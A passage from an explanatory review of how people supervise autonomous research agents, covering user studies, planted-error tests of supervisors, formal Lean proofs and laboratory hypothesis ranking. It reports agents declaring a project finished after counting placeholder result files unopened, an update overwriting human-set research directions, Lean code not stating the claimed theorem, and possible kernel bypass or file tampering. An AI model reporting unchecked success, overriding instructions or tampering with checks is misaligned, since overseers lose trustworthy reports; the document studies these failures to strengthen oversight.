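| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers misjudged |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of actions | 39% | 8% |
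| Answer with linked evidence | 52% | 17% |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 0% |

The ranking is tentative because each summary was paired with different tasks, and for some tasks the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct judgment. The participants' explanations are more informative than the ranking. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. Others trusted an answer because the screen showed evidence for it.

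For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface around requirements and assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy did not improve meaningfully. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than users of the old display were. With 12 participants, the study may have been too small to detect a modest gain in accuracy, but the result suggests that speed and users' confidence are unreliable ways to judge an interface.

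Some faults don't show up in any summary of the output. *Autonomous Research Agents* describes an experiment by Wang and Wang (2026) in which a coding agent received human feedback based only on what its programs produced. The agent never completed a full task. Many different bugs can produce the same visible result, so the people giving feedback could not locate the cause. The agent began to converge on a solution once the feedback was based on the code as well.

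### Watching a hundred papers at once

A supervisor can hardly read the code of a hundred projects. Pal and Mueller (2026) designed *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* for supervising a whole collection of projects. They applied it to 103 papers by FARS, an autonomous research system, along with an automated reviewer's scores and comments.

The interface has seven views. One shows the spread of scores. Three cover the weaknesses the reviewer named: which ones occur together, which are more common in low-scoring papers, and how they change over time. Two more follow research themes and compare fields. The last plots each paper's novelty against its score to help the supervisor choose what to read.

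About three-quarters of the papers scored between 5 and 6 out of 10, so the scores alone gave little guidance. The weakness views were more useful, showing that poor baselines, missing related work and insufficient statistical checks were more common among papers that scored below 5. A supervisor who sees the same weakness across a collection can change the system's instructions once instead of correcting every paper.

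However, the scores and the weaknesses come from the same reviews, so the link between them partly reflects the reviewer. If the reviewer missed a fault, the paper could look sound in all seven views. Pal and Mueller acknowledge that the interface does not validate claims and present it as a way to direct expert attention.

The case study shows which patterns the interface can display, but not whether it improves supervision. That would need a user test, which could involve giving one group of supervisors the interface and another group a plain list of papers and scores, allowing both the same amount of time, and comparing how many faulty papers each group found.

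### The supervisor as final adversary

AGON gives the supervisor a more combative role. Sun and colleagues describe the human as the final adversary, who tries to refute whatever has survived the reviewer agents and can block any artifact. AGON is supposed to supply experiment logs, audit reports and the evidence for each claim, so that the supervisor doesn't have to search for them.

A failure in one of AGON's robotics projects, described in an appendix that AGON itself wrote, shows how detailed the evidence for human supervision has to be. An auditing agent concluded that the project had found its best design, and the system began drafting a paper. But more than thirty result files for that design contained only placeholders. The agent had checked that the folders existed and counted the files without opening them. The project had also met none of the six statistical conditions the researchers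 had set for starting the paper.

The researchers discovered this the next morning. They gave the same files to a single model and told it only to take over the project and decide the next step. It found the problem as soon as it opened the files.

A link from a claim to a file would not have helped a supervisor who didn't open the file. For the claim that short texts save 6% of training time, a better evidence sheet would show the relevant rows of the results and the number of training steps for each model. It should also list what the agent assumed, what it could not find and which checks nobody has run. Otherwise, supervisors may accept a wrong answer merely because evidence is present, an effect that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed.

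Supervisors can also reject sound work. The same appendix describes how researchers spent a day convinced that a robotics experiment had collapsed, because videos showed floating objects and grippers closing on empty air. The video software had frozen, and the robot had behaved correctly. The main text describes similar videos as signs of real failures that the agents overlooked. The two passages may concern different runs, but nobody could have told a real failure from a rendering fault from the video alone.

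### Testing the supervisor

*Autonomous Research Agents* concludes that human oversight is "another verification stage whose reliability must itself be established". Designers often cite a human in the loop as a safeguard without specifying what the person checks, what information they see, or how often they are right. The survey argues that oversight catches errors only when people see the relevant layer of the work, trust the system to the right degree, and have a track record of telling good work from bad.

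A list of approvals doesn't show whether a supervisor is checking the work. Forty approvals in a row could come from a supervisor who carefully read forty sound plans or from one who read nothing. To tell them apart, someone has to know in advance which plans should be rejected, and the simplest way is to plant errors in some of them.

Suppose a laboratory slips 20 experiment plans with known faults into a supervisor's queue, along with 80 plans that experts have thoroughly checked:

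| | Rejected | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| 20 plans with a planted fault | 14 | 6 |
| 80 sound plans | 8 | 72 |

The hit rate is 14 out of 20, or 70%, and the false-alarm rate is 8 out of 80, or 10%. If *f* is the share of real plans that are faulty, *h* the hit rate and *a* the false-alarm rate, the share of approved plans that are still faulty is

*f*(1 − *h*) / [*f*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *f*)(1 − *a*)].

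If 10% of real plans are faulty, about 3.6% of the plans this supervisor approves will be faulty. For a supervisor with the 39% hit rate from the programming experiment and no false alarms, the figure would be 6.3%. Someone who rejected half of all plans at random would catch more of the faulty plans (50%), but 10% of the approved plans would still be faulty. The test has to include sound plans to detect this kind of indiscriminate rejection.

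Twenty planted faults give only a rough estimate. Catching 14 of them is consistent with a true hit rate anywhere from about 48% to 85%, and narrowing the margin to ten points either way would take about 80 faults. The choice of faults matters even more. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the share of people who repaired the hidden defect ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so a laboratory that plants only easy faults will get an inflated hit rate.

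Supervisors may also behave differently once they know about the test. Halfway through that experiment, participants saw the results of their first three solutions, and the share of hidden defects they repaired then rose from 28% to 51%. One participant said an unexpected failure had suggested that "there might be a trap in the questions". Practice may account for some of the rise, but if expecting a trap makes people check better, planted errors would improve supervision as well as measure it. The laboratory would have to record every planted fault separately and remove each one before the run continued.

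Measures that are easier to collect are less reliable. Participants' confidence was high whether or not they had found the defect. Counting clicks and keystrokes could also mislead, because participants who repaired a defect spent 62% of the task without typing, perhaps because they were reading, compared with 43% for those who missed it. Time on the task is a better sign. Participants who repaired a defect took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it, although some of the extra time went into the repair itself.

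### How many papers can one person check?

FARS produced more than 166 papers in about 417 hours of continuous operation, or roughly 67 a week. A supervisor who spends 20 hours a week reviewing them has about 18 minutes per paper.

The programming experiment gives a rough idea of how long a genuine check takes. Finding and repairing a defect in one short function took 10.8 minutes on average. If a paper depends on ten pieces of code of that size, checking them takes 1.8 hours, not counting the time to consider the question, the design or the literature. At that rate, checking the code for 67 papers a week would take about 120 hours, or three people working full time, while one person with 20 hours a week could check the code for 11.

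The supervisor could instead skim everything. Suppose 10% of the papers have a serious flaw, a full check catches 70% of flaws with 10% false alarms, and an 18-minute skim catches 20% of flaws with none:

| Each week | Skim all 67 | Check 11 fully, release no others |
|---|---|---|
| Papers released | About 66 | About 9 |
| Flawed papers released | About 5 | One every three weeks |

Skimming finds more flaws in total, about 1.3 a week compared with 0.8 for the full check. The full check still leads to far fewer flawed publications, because unchecked papers stay unpublished. Only the time and output figures come from measurements. The other rates are assumptions, but the conflict between volume and checking does not depend on their exact values. When a system produces papers faster than people can check them, the laboratory has to decide whether to hold the unchecked papers or publish them.

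Mission Control could help the supervisor choose the 11, provided its scores are related to real faults. The 11 should still include a few papers chosen at random, to reveal problems that the scores miss.

### Who answers for the claims?

The developers of pAI/MSc and AutoResearchClaw leave responsibility for the claims with the researcher, and Liu and colleagues encourage authors to disclose their use of such systems.

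Dissanayake and colleagues doubt that a final approval step is enough to make this responsibility meaningful. An agent lets people produce work they could not have produced themselves and may be unable to evaluate. One participant understood what the code should output but didn't fully understand how it worked, and accepted it after running the tests. That person would be formally responsible for a fault they had not been in a position to find.

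Using more agents makes the problem harder. AGON reports that, in the case of the empty result files, the scientist agent assumed that the auditor had checked the results, the auditor treated the statistical conditions as the reviewer's job, and the writer assumed that the scientist had verified everything. A later update also overwrote four research directions that the researchers had written into the project's records. No agent had the task of checking that human instructions had been carried out.

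Sun and colleagues conclude that only the human supervisor spans all the roles and can close such gaps. Their follow-up test weakens the argument, since a single model with access to the whole project caught the error immediately. An agent assigned to check the whole project, or a few lines of code that reject empty files, might have been enough. Sun and colleagues accept that people would not be strictly necessary if simpler checks like these could eliminate the failures they describe.

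Such checks would leave the supervisor more time for faults that software cannot find, but they would not settle who is responsible for a claim that turns out to be wrong. One workable rule is to assign responsibility claim by claim. For each central claim, the paper's records would list who checked it, what they opened, and whether they reran the code. A supervisor with time for 11 papers a week could then take responsibility for those 11. The other 56 would have to wait, go to another named person, or carry a clear notice that nobody had checked them.

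## How does oversight differ between mathematics, computing and laboratory science?

How much a supervisor has to check personally depends on what an outside test can settle and how long the test takes. A computer can check every step of a proof, and anyone with the code can rerun a computational experiment. A laboratory test may take months, use up scarce samples or endanger someone, so a person usually decides which tests are worth running.

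### A reviewer that checks every step

The mathematical projects described here all use Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Its core program, the kernel, confirms that each step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. Translating a proof into this form is called formalization. An author can leave a gap by writing "sorry", so a finished proof must not contain that word.

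Persuasive prose can't make Lean accept an invalid proof, and an executor can revise a proof against Lean's checks any number of times without learning to exploit them. But a proof can pass even if the statement isn't what the mathematician meant, because Lean only checks the proof of the statement it receives.

By Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Suppose the formal version allowed zero by mistake. It would be false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and agents would waste time trying to prove it. Now suppose it required *n* to be both greater than 2 and less than 2. No such number exists, so the statement would be vacuously true, and Lean would accept a very short proof. The second mistake is more dangerous because an accepted proof looks like a success.

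Testa (2026) warned in *Maintaining a Large Formalization Project 2* that definitions and statements written by AI miss the intended meaning more often than those written by people, though in Testa's experience people tend to notice the mismatch quickly.

### Eleven days on Fermat's Last Theorem

Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. Two months into the review, a question from one reviewer exposed a serious gap, which took Wiles more than a year to repair. Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof in September 2026. Dozens of Claude agents had written it in 11 days, in 13 million lines of Lean.

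Some early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform that its builders at Columbia University describe as a tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs (DAPLab, 2026). Any agent could split a statement into smaller ones, and the platform showed which statements were ready to work on. Because each statement and its proof had their own files, many agents could work at once.

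Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* (2026) reports that people wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem and otherwise commented on priorities or offered encouragement. For example, the researcher Tianyi Peng told the agents that one construction "sounds high priority". Peng could keep this on-the-loop supervision light because Lean was checking the proofs.

Agents usually checked that one another's statements were true as written before anyone tried to prove them. On the last morning, one reviewer agent passed a false lemma, but a second agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only reasoned about. That evening, another agent objected to a different lemma that a reviewer had passed. The reviewer had assumed that two maps must be equal if they agree after multiplication by a number *r*, but they can differ by a point that multiplication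 by *r* sends to zero. The reviewer rechecked its argument and admitted the mistake.

Neither error could have produced a false theorem, because nobody can prove a false statement in Lean if it works correctly. The reviews saved time. In an experimental paper, by contrast, a mistake that every reviewer misses can reach the reader.

When the Prove2Me platform marked the theorem as proved, it had compiled each proof separately, taking the smaller statements beneath it as given. An agent therefore told the team to describe the theorem as proved on the platform, "pending the independent re-check". The team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform, then built them as a single project. Two outside tools checked the released files. One confirmed that the final statement matched a reference version and that the proof used no extra axioms. The other, a separately written version of Lean's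 kernel, accepted every declaration.

After these checks, a reader who only wants to know whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true has just one short statement to read. The project also derives the version of the theorem in Mathlib, Lean's main community library, so a badly chosen definition in the middle of the proof can't weaken the conclusion. A reader who wants to reuse the middle of the proof has more to check, because the project's versions of several famous theorems cover only the cases this proof needs. The documentation warns against citing them as the general results.

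### A thousand agents without a researcher

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, in which 1,000 agents reproduced the proof without guidance from a researcher. One lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers, which claimed tasks and shared notes in a common database. They finished in 28.7 hours, using a third of the output tokens and producing a proof one-seventh as long.

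The two runs are not a fair test of whether steering helps, because the second used a newer model and started with 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence outline of the approach, the necessary definitions, and 47 lemmas proved in the first run. People had made some of the important choices before the agents started.

Martin and colleagues did supervise the agents' conduct. Each agent worked without internet access, software screened every command and file edit before it took effect, and a monitor later reviewed what the team had done. Lean can't replace these precautions, since a correct proof doesn't show what else an agent did on the machine.

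A correct proof also need not be useful to mathematicians. When asked to assess the first proof, Claude said it was unreadable as mathematics. The published files have no comments, and about two in five of their theorem statements repeat one in another file. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project at Imperial College London to formalize the theorem, called the result an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement". But The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* (2026) reports that Buzzard thinks we learn nothing about mathematics itself from it.

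Buzzard and six other specialists want a large formalization effort to be coordinated. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) warns that a rushed one would probably do lasting damage. People have to decide what belongs in a shared library and in what form, and proof checkers add to that work because agents can now produce far more checked code than people can read.

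### A fault in a published proof

The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents that formalized the classification in 24 days, writing 43.1 million lines of Lean.

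The agents started from a blueprint that drew on 139 papers and books and set 108 milestones (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, project website, 2026). The finished version lists 715 papers and books. The milestones were divided into about 380 smaller tasks, according to a Chinese news report (Huxiu, *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩*, 2026). The website credits 31 people, which suggests much more human involvement than in the Fermat project, although it doesn't show how they spent their time.

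Formalization also exposed problems in the original literature. Most were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, but Axiom counted 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, on which the classification depends. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) reports that the theorem is true but its proof was wrong. According to Huxiu, a claim in the 1986 proof fails for one group, and the repair involved two specialists, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon. It used theory that Solomon had published in 1976 and required a new result.

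When Lean rejects a step, the cause may be a bad translation, a gap in the published argument or a false theorem. Agents can do much of the work of finding out which, but Axiom still consulted several of the group theorists whose work the classification rests on. It plans to publish a list of the errors.

The final statement is also harder to judge than Fermat's. It lists 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones, and each needs a correct definition. If the definition of one family admitted extra groups, the theorem would be weaker than mathematicians believe, but Lean could still accept the proof. Anyone who accepts the result without reading the definitions is relying on whoever wrote or checked them.

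### Three papers withdrawn overnight

OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model on 6 October 2026. The manuscripts reported solutions to, or progress on, 372 of about 4,000 problems that the company had given the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on.

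None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a proof in Lean, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formalization. About 45% of all the manuscripts came with some Lean code. The withdrawals therefore aren't evidence against proof checkers. A complete formal proof should have exposed the mistake, because a step with the wrong sign would not have followed from the one before. OpenAI had warned in the release that some results without formal proofs "could have issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

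The label "comes with Lean code" can still mislead. Of the 290 results with such code, about 38 (13%) have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage from the Xena post quoted by the Mathstodon user theHigherGeometer (2026). One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, in full generality, but the main theorem in its code is an impressive corollary from the paper, not the conjecture itself. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem.

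The question arose again in December. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check* (2026) describes six papers on spaces that have the shape of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. Lean accepted the proof that one such space exists, which is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The papers also claim that there are infinitely many, which goes beyond the theorem Lean checked.

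Xena advises readers to test AI-written Lean code before relying on it, and notes that nobody has yet systematically tested the October release. Tests may need to look for cheating as well as mismatched statements. Testa lists ways an AI might bypass the kernel or tamper with the files that Lean produces. Lean's kernel also had a bug in 2026 that could undermine Lean's guarantee, which is a reason to run a second, separately written checker, as Anthropic did.

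A supervisor can use these distinctions to divide the work. If a paper's main theorem has a tested formal proof, the supervisor needs to read the statement and its definitions. If the code covers only a corollary, a referee still needs to check the rest of the argument, and if there is no code, the whole paper. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had released only ten results. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that people wrote those manuscripts with the model, which then formalized the results. The later release had 722 manuscripts, so much of the reading fell to outsiders. Mathematicians advising OpenAI called that release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*).

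### What a rerun leaves open

In computing, the nearest equivalent to Lean is rerunning the code. This shows whether a reported number can be reproduced, but it also repeats any mistakes in the experiment, as it would have with the zeros in the cross-validation study.

In *AI Agents as a Research Team*, Gebran and Bentley (2026) give a clearer example from astronomy. They supervised nine agents (an orchestrator and eight specialists) that worked on a neural network for predicting a star's spectrum, which is the amount of light it gives off at each wavelength. The network's nine numerical inputs include the star's temperature and the amounts of five chemical elements.

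Software usually rescales such inputs before training, so that a temperature in the thousands doesn't outweigh a small chemical abundance. The test must use the same rescaling. One evaluation didn't, and its average error was about 0.024. Another used the right rescaling, and its average error was 0.003681, less than a sixth as large. Two of the agents noticed the inconsistency, and the researchers accepted the second figure. Rerunning the first evaluation would only have reproduced the wrong number. The evaluations also differed in numerical precision, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from the rescaling.

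This fault had a correct answer, but other choices required judgment. The agents briefly tried four alternative network designs, and none replaced the original. Longer training might have changed how the designs compared, so the researchers presented the tests as exploratory and did not rank them.

The average error covers 21,657 simulated spectra, but the network's accuracy varies with temperature and chemical composition. Part of the reason for modelling individual elements was to study stars with unusual chemistry, so a low average could hide poor results on the stars that matter most. A program can calculate the error for any group of stars, but someone has to decide which group matters for the study.

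### A tournament before the laboratory

Agents can propose experiments much faster than a laboratory can perform them, so Google's Co-Scientist tries to choose the best candidates first. Gottweis and colleagues described the system in the 2025 preprint *Towards an AI co-scientist*, and *Nature* published the work in May 2026.

A scientist gives the system a research goal in ordinary language. A generation agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses, and a reflection agent reviews them for correctness, novelty and testability. A ranking agent compares the hypotheses in pairs, using simulated debates of several turns for the leading ones and a shorter comparison for weaker ones. An evolution agent combines or simplifies good ideas to produce new hypotheses. Another agent looks for recurring criticisms and passes them on to the others. The scientist can add hypotheses or reviews at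 any time.

The ranking uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. If two hypotheses have ratings *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub>, the expected chance that A wins is

1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>).

A new hypothesis starts with a rating of 1200 and has a 24% chance of beating one rated 1400. If it wins, it would gain about 24 points, instead of the 16 it would gain for beating an equally rated hypothesis, assuming a step size of 32, which is common in chess.

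A language model decides which hypothesis wins each match, so the rating measures how persuasive a hypothesis is to that model, unlike a chess rating, which summarises the results of real games. Gottweis and colleagues found that answers with higher ratings were more often correct on a set of difficult science questions, which is some evidence that the ratings reflect correctness. However, those questions had known answers, and a shared blind spot could still give a wrong hypothesis a top rating.

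People therefore chose what to test. In a project on acute myeloid leukaemia, a cancer of the blood, specialists assessed the system's suggestions for new uses of drugs and selected a few. Several of these inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. In a project on liver scarring, researchers at Stanford tested drugs aimed at three targets the system had proposed. Drugs aimed at two of the targets reduced scarring in small pieces of liver tissue grown from human cells.

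A third project concerned pieces of DNA that spread between species of bacteria. Researchers at Imperial College London had already found how this happens through years of experiments but had not yet published it. Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding that the DNA can use tails from different viruses to enter different bacteria. The hypothesis could be checked quickly only because the experiments had already been done.

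These are real successes, but they don't give a success rate for the system's hypotheses, because people chose which ones to test in the laboratory. They also don't show that the tournament chose better than the specialists would have alone. Tests on cells in a dish can't show whether a drug is safe or effective in patients.

In August 2026, Google presented a closed-loop successor in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*. In a closed loop, the system uses the results of one experiment to choose the next. If nobody approves each experiment, people have to set more of the limits in advance, such as which materials the system may use, how much it may spend and which results should stop it.

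Mistakes in a laboratory can be harder to undo than mistakes in computing. An agent that mixes the wrong chemicals may destroy the only sample or injure someone, so requiring approval before such a step is safer than relying on a person to watch and object. Routine measurements on replaceable samples need less protection.

### A question the agents could raise but not settle

Astronomers can't experiment on a star, for example by adding magnesium to see how its light changes, so they depend on observations and on simulations of the physics.

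Gebran and Bentley's agents varied the magnesium in the network's input and found that, for cool stars, the predicted spectrum did not change steadily in one direction as magnesium rose. This could reflect real physics or a flaw in the network. The reviewer agent for spectroscopy objected to presenting the result as evidence that the network followed the physics.

The researchers kept the result in the paper and reported it as a possible problem, which settled what the paper could claim. To find out whether the pattern was real, they would need to run SYNSPEC, a program that calculates spectra from physical models, with different amounts of magnesium and everything else held fixed. If SYNSPEC showed the same pattern, the network would have copied the simulation correctly. Telescope observations would still be needed to show whether real stars behave that way, and the study used only simulated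 spectra.

Here the humans were in the loop, since they approved each milestone before the specialists began. They estimate that the analysis and first draft took less than a week, but they did not compare this with people working alone. The evidence about the supervision is also thin, because it comes from a summary that the orchestrator agent wrote afterwards without the original conversations. A supervisor who wants to show that human judgment mattered should keep those conversations, because otherwise the main evidence is the supervised system's own account.

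| Field | Outside check | What agents review | What people must still judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A proof checker confirms every step, in hours even for a huge proof | Whether intermediate statements are true and worth proving | Whether the formal statement and its definitions say what was meant, and whether the result matters |
| Computing | Anyone with the code and data can rerun it, often within hours or days | Code, logs, data handling and the match between results and claims | What to measure, which comparison is fair, and how far the result applies |
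| Laboratory science | Physical experiments, which can take months or years | Plausibility, novelty and testability of hypotheses | Which tests justify their cost and danger, and what a result in cells means for patients |
| Observational science | New observations, or simulations that stand in for them | Odd patterns, calibration and the wording of claims | Whether a pattern is real or comes from the model, and what to report while that is unknown |
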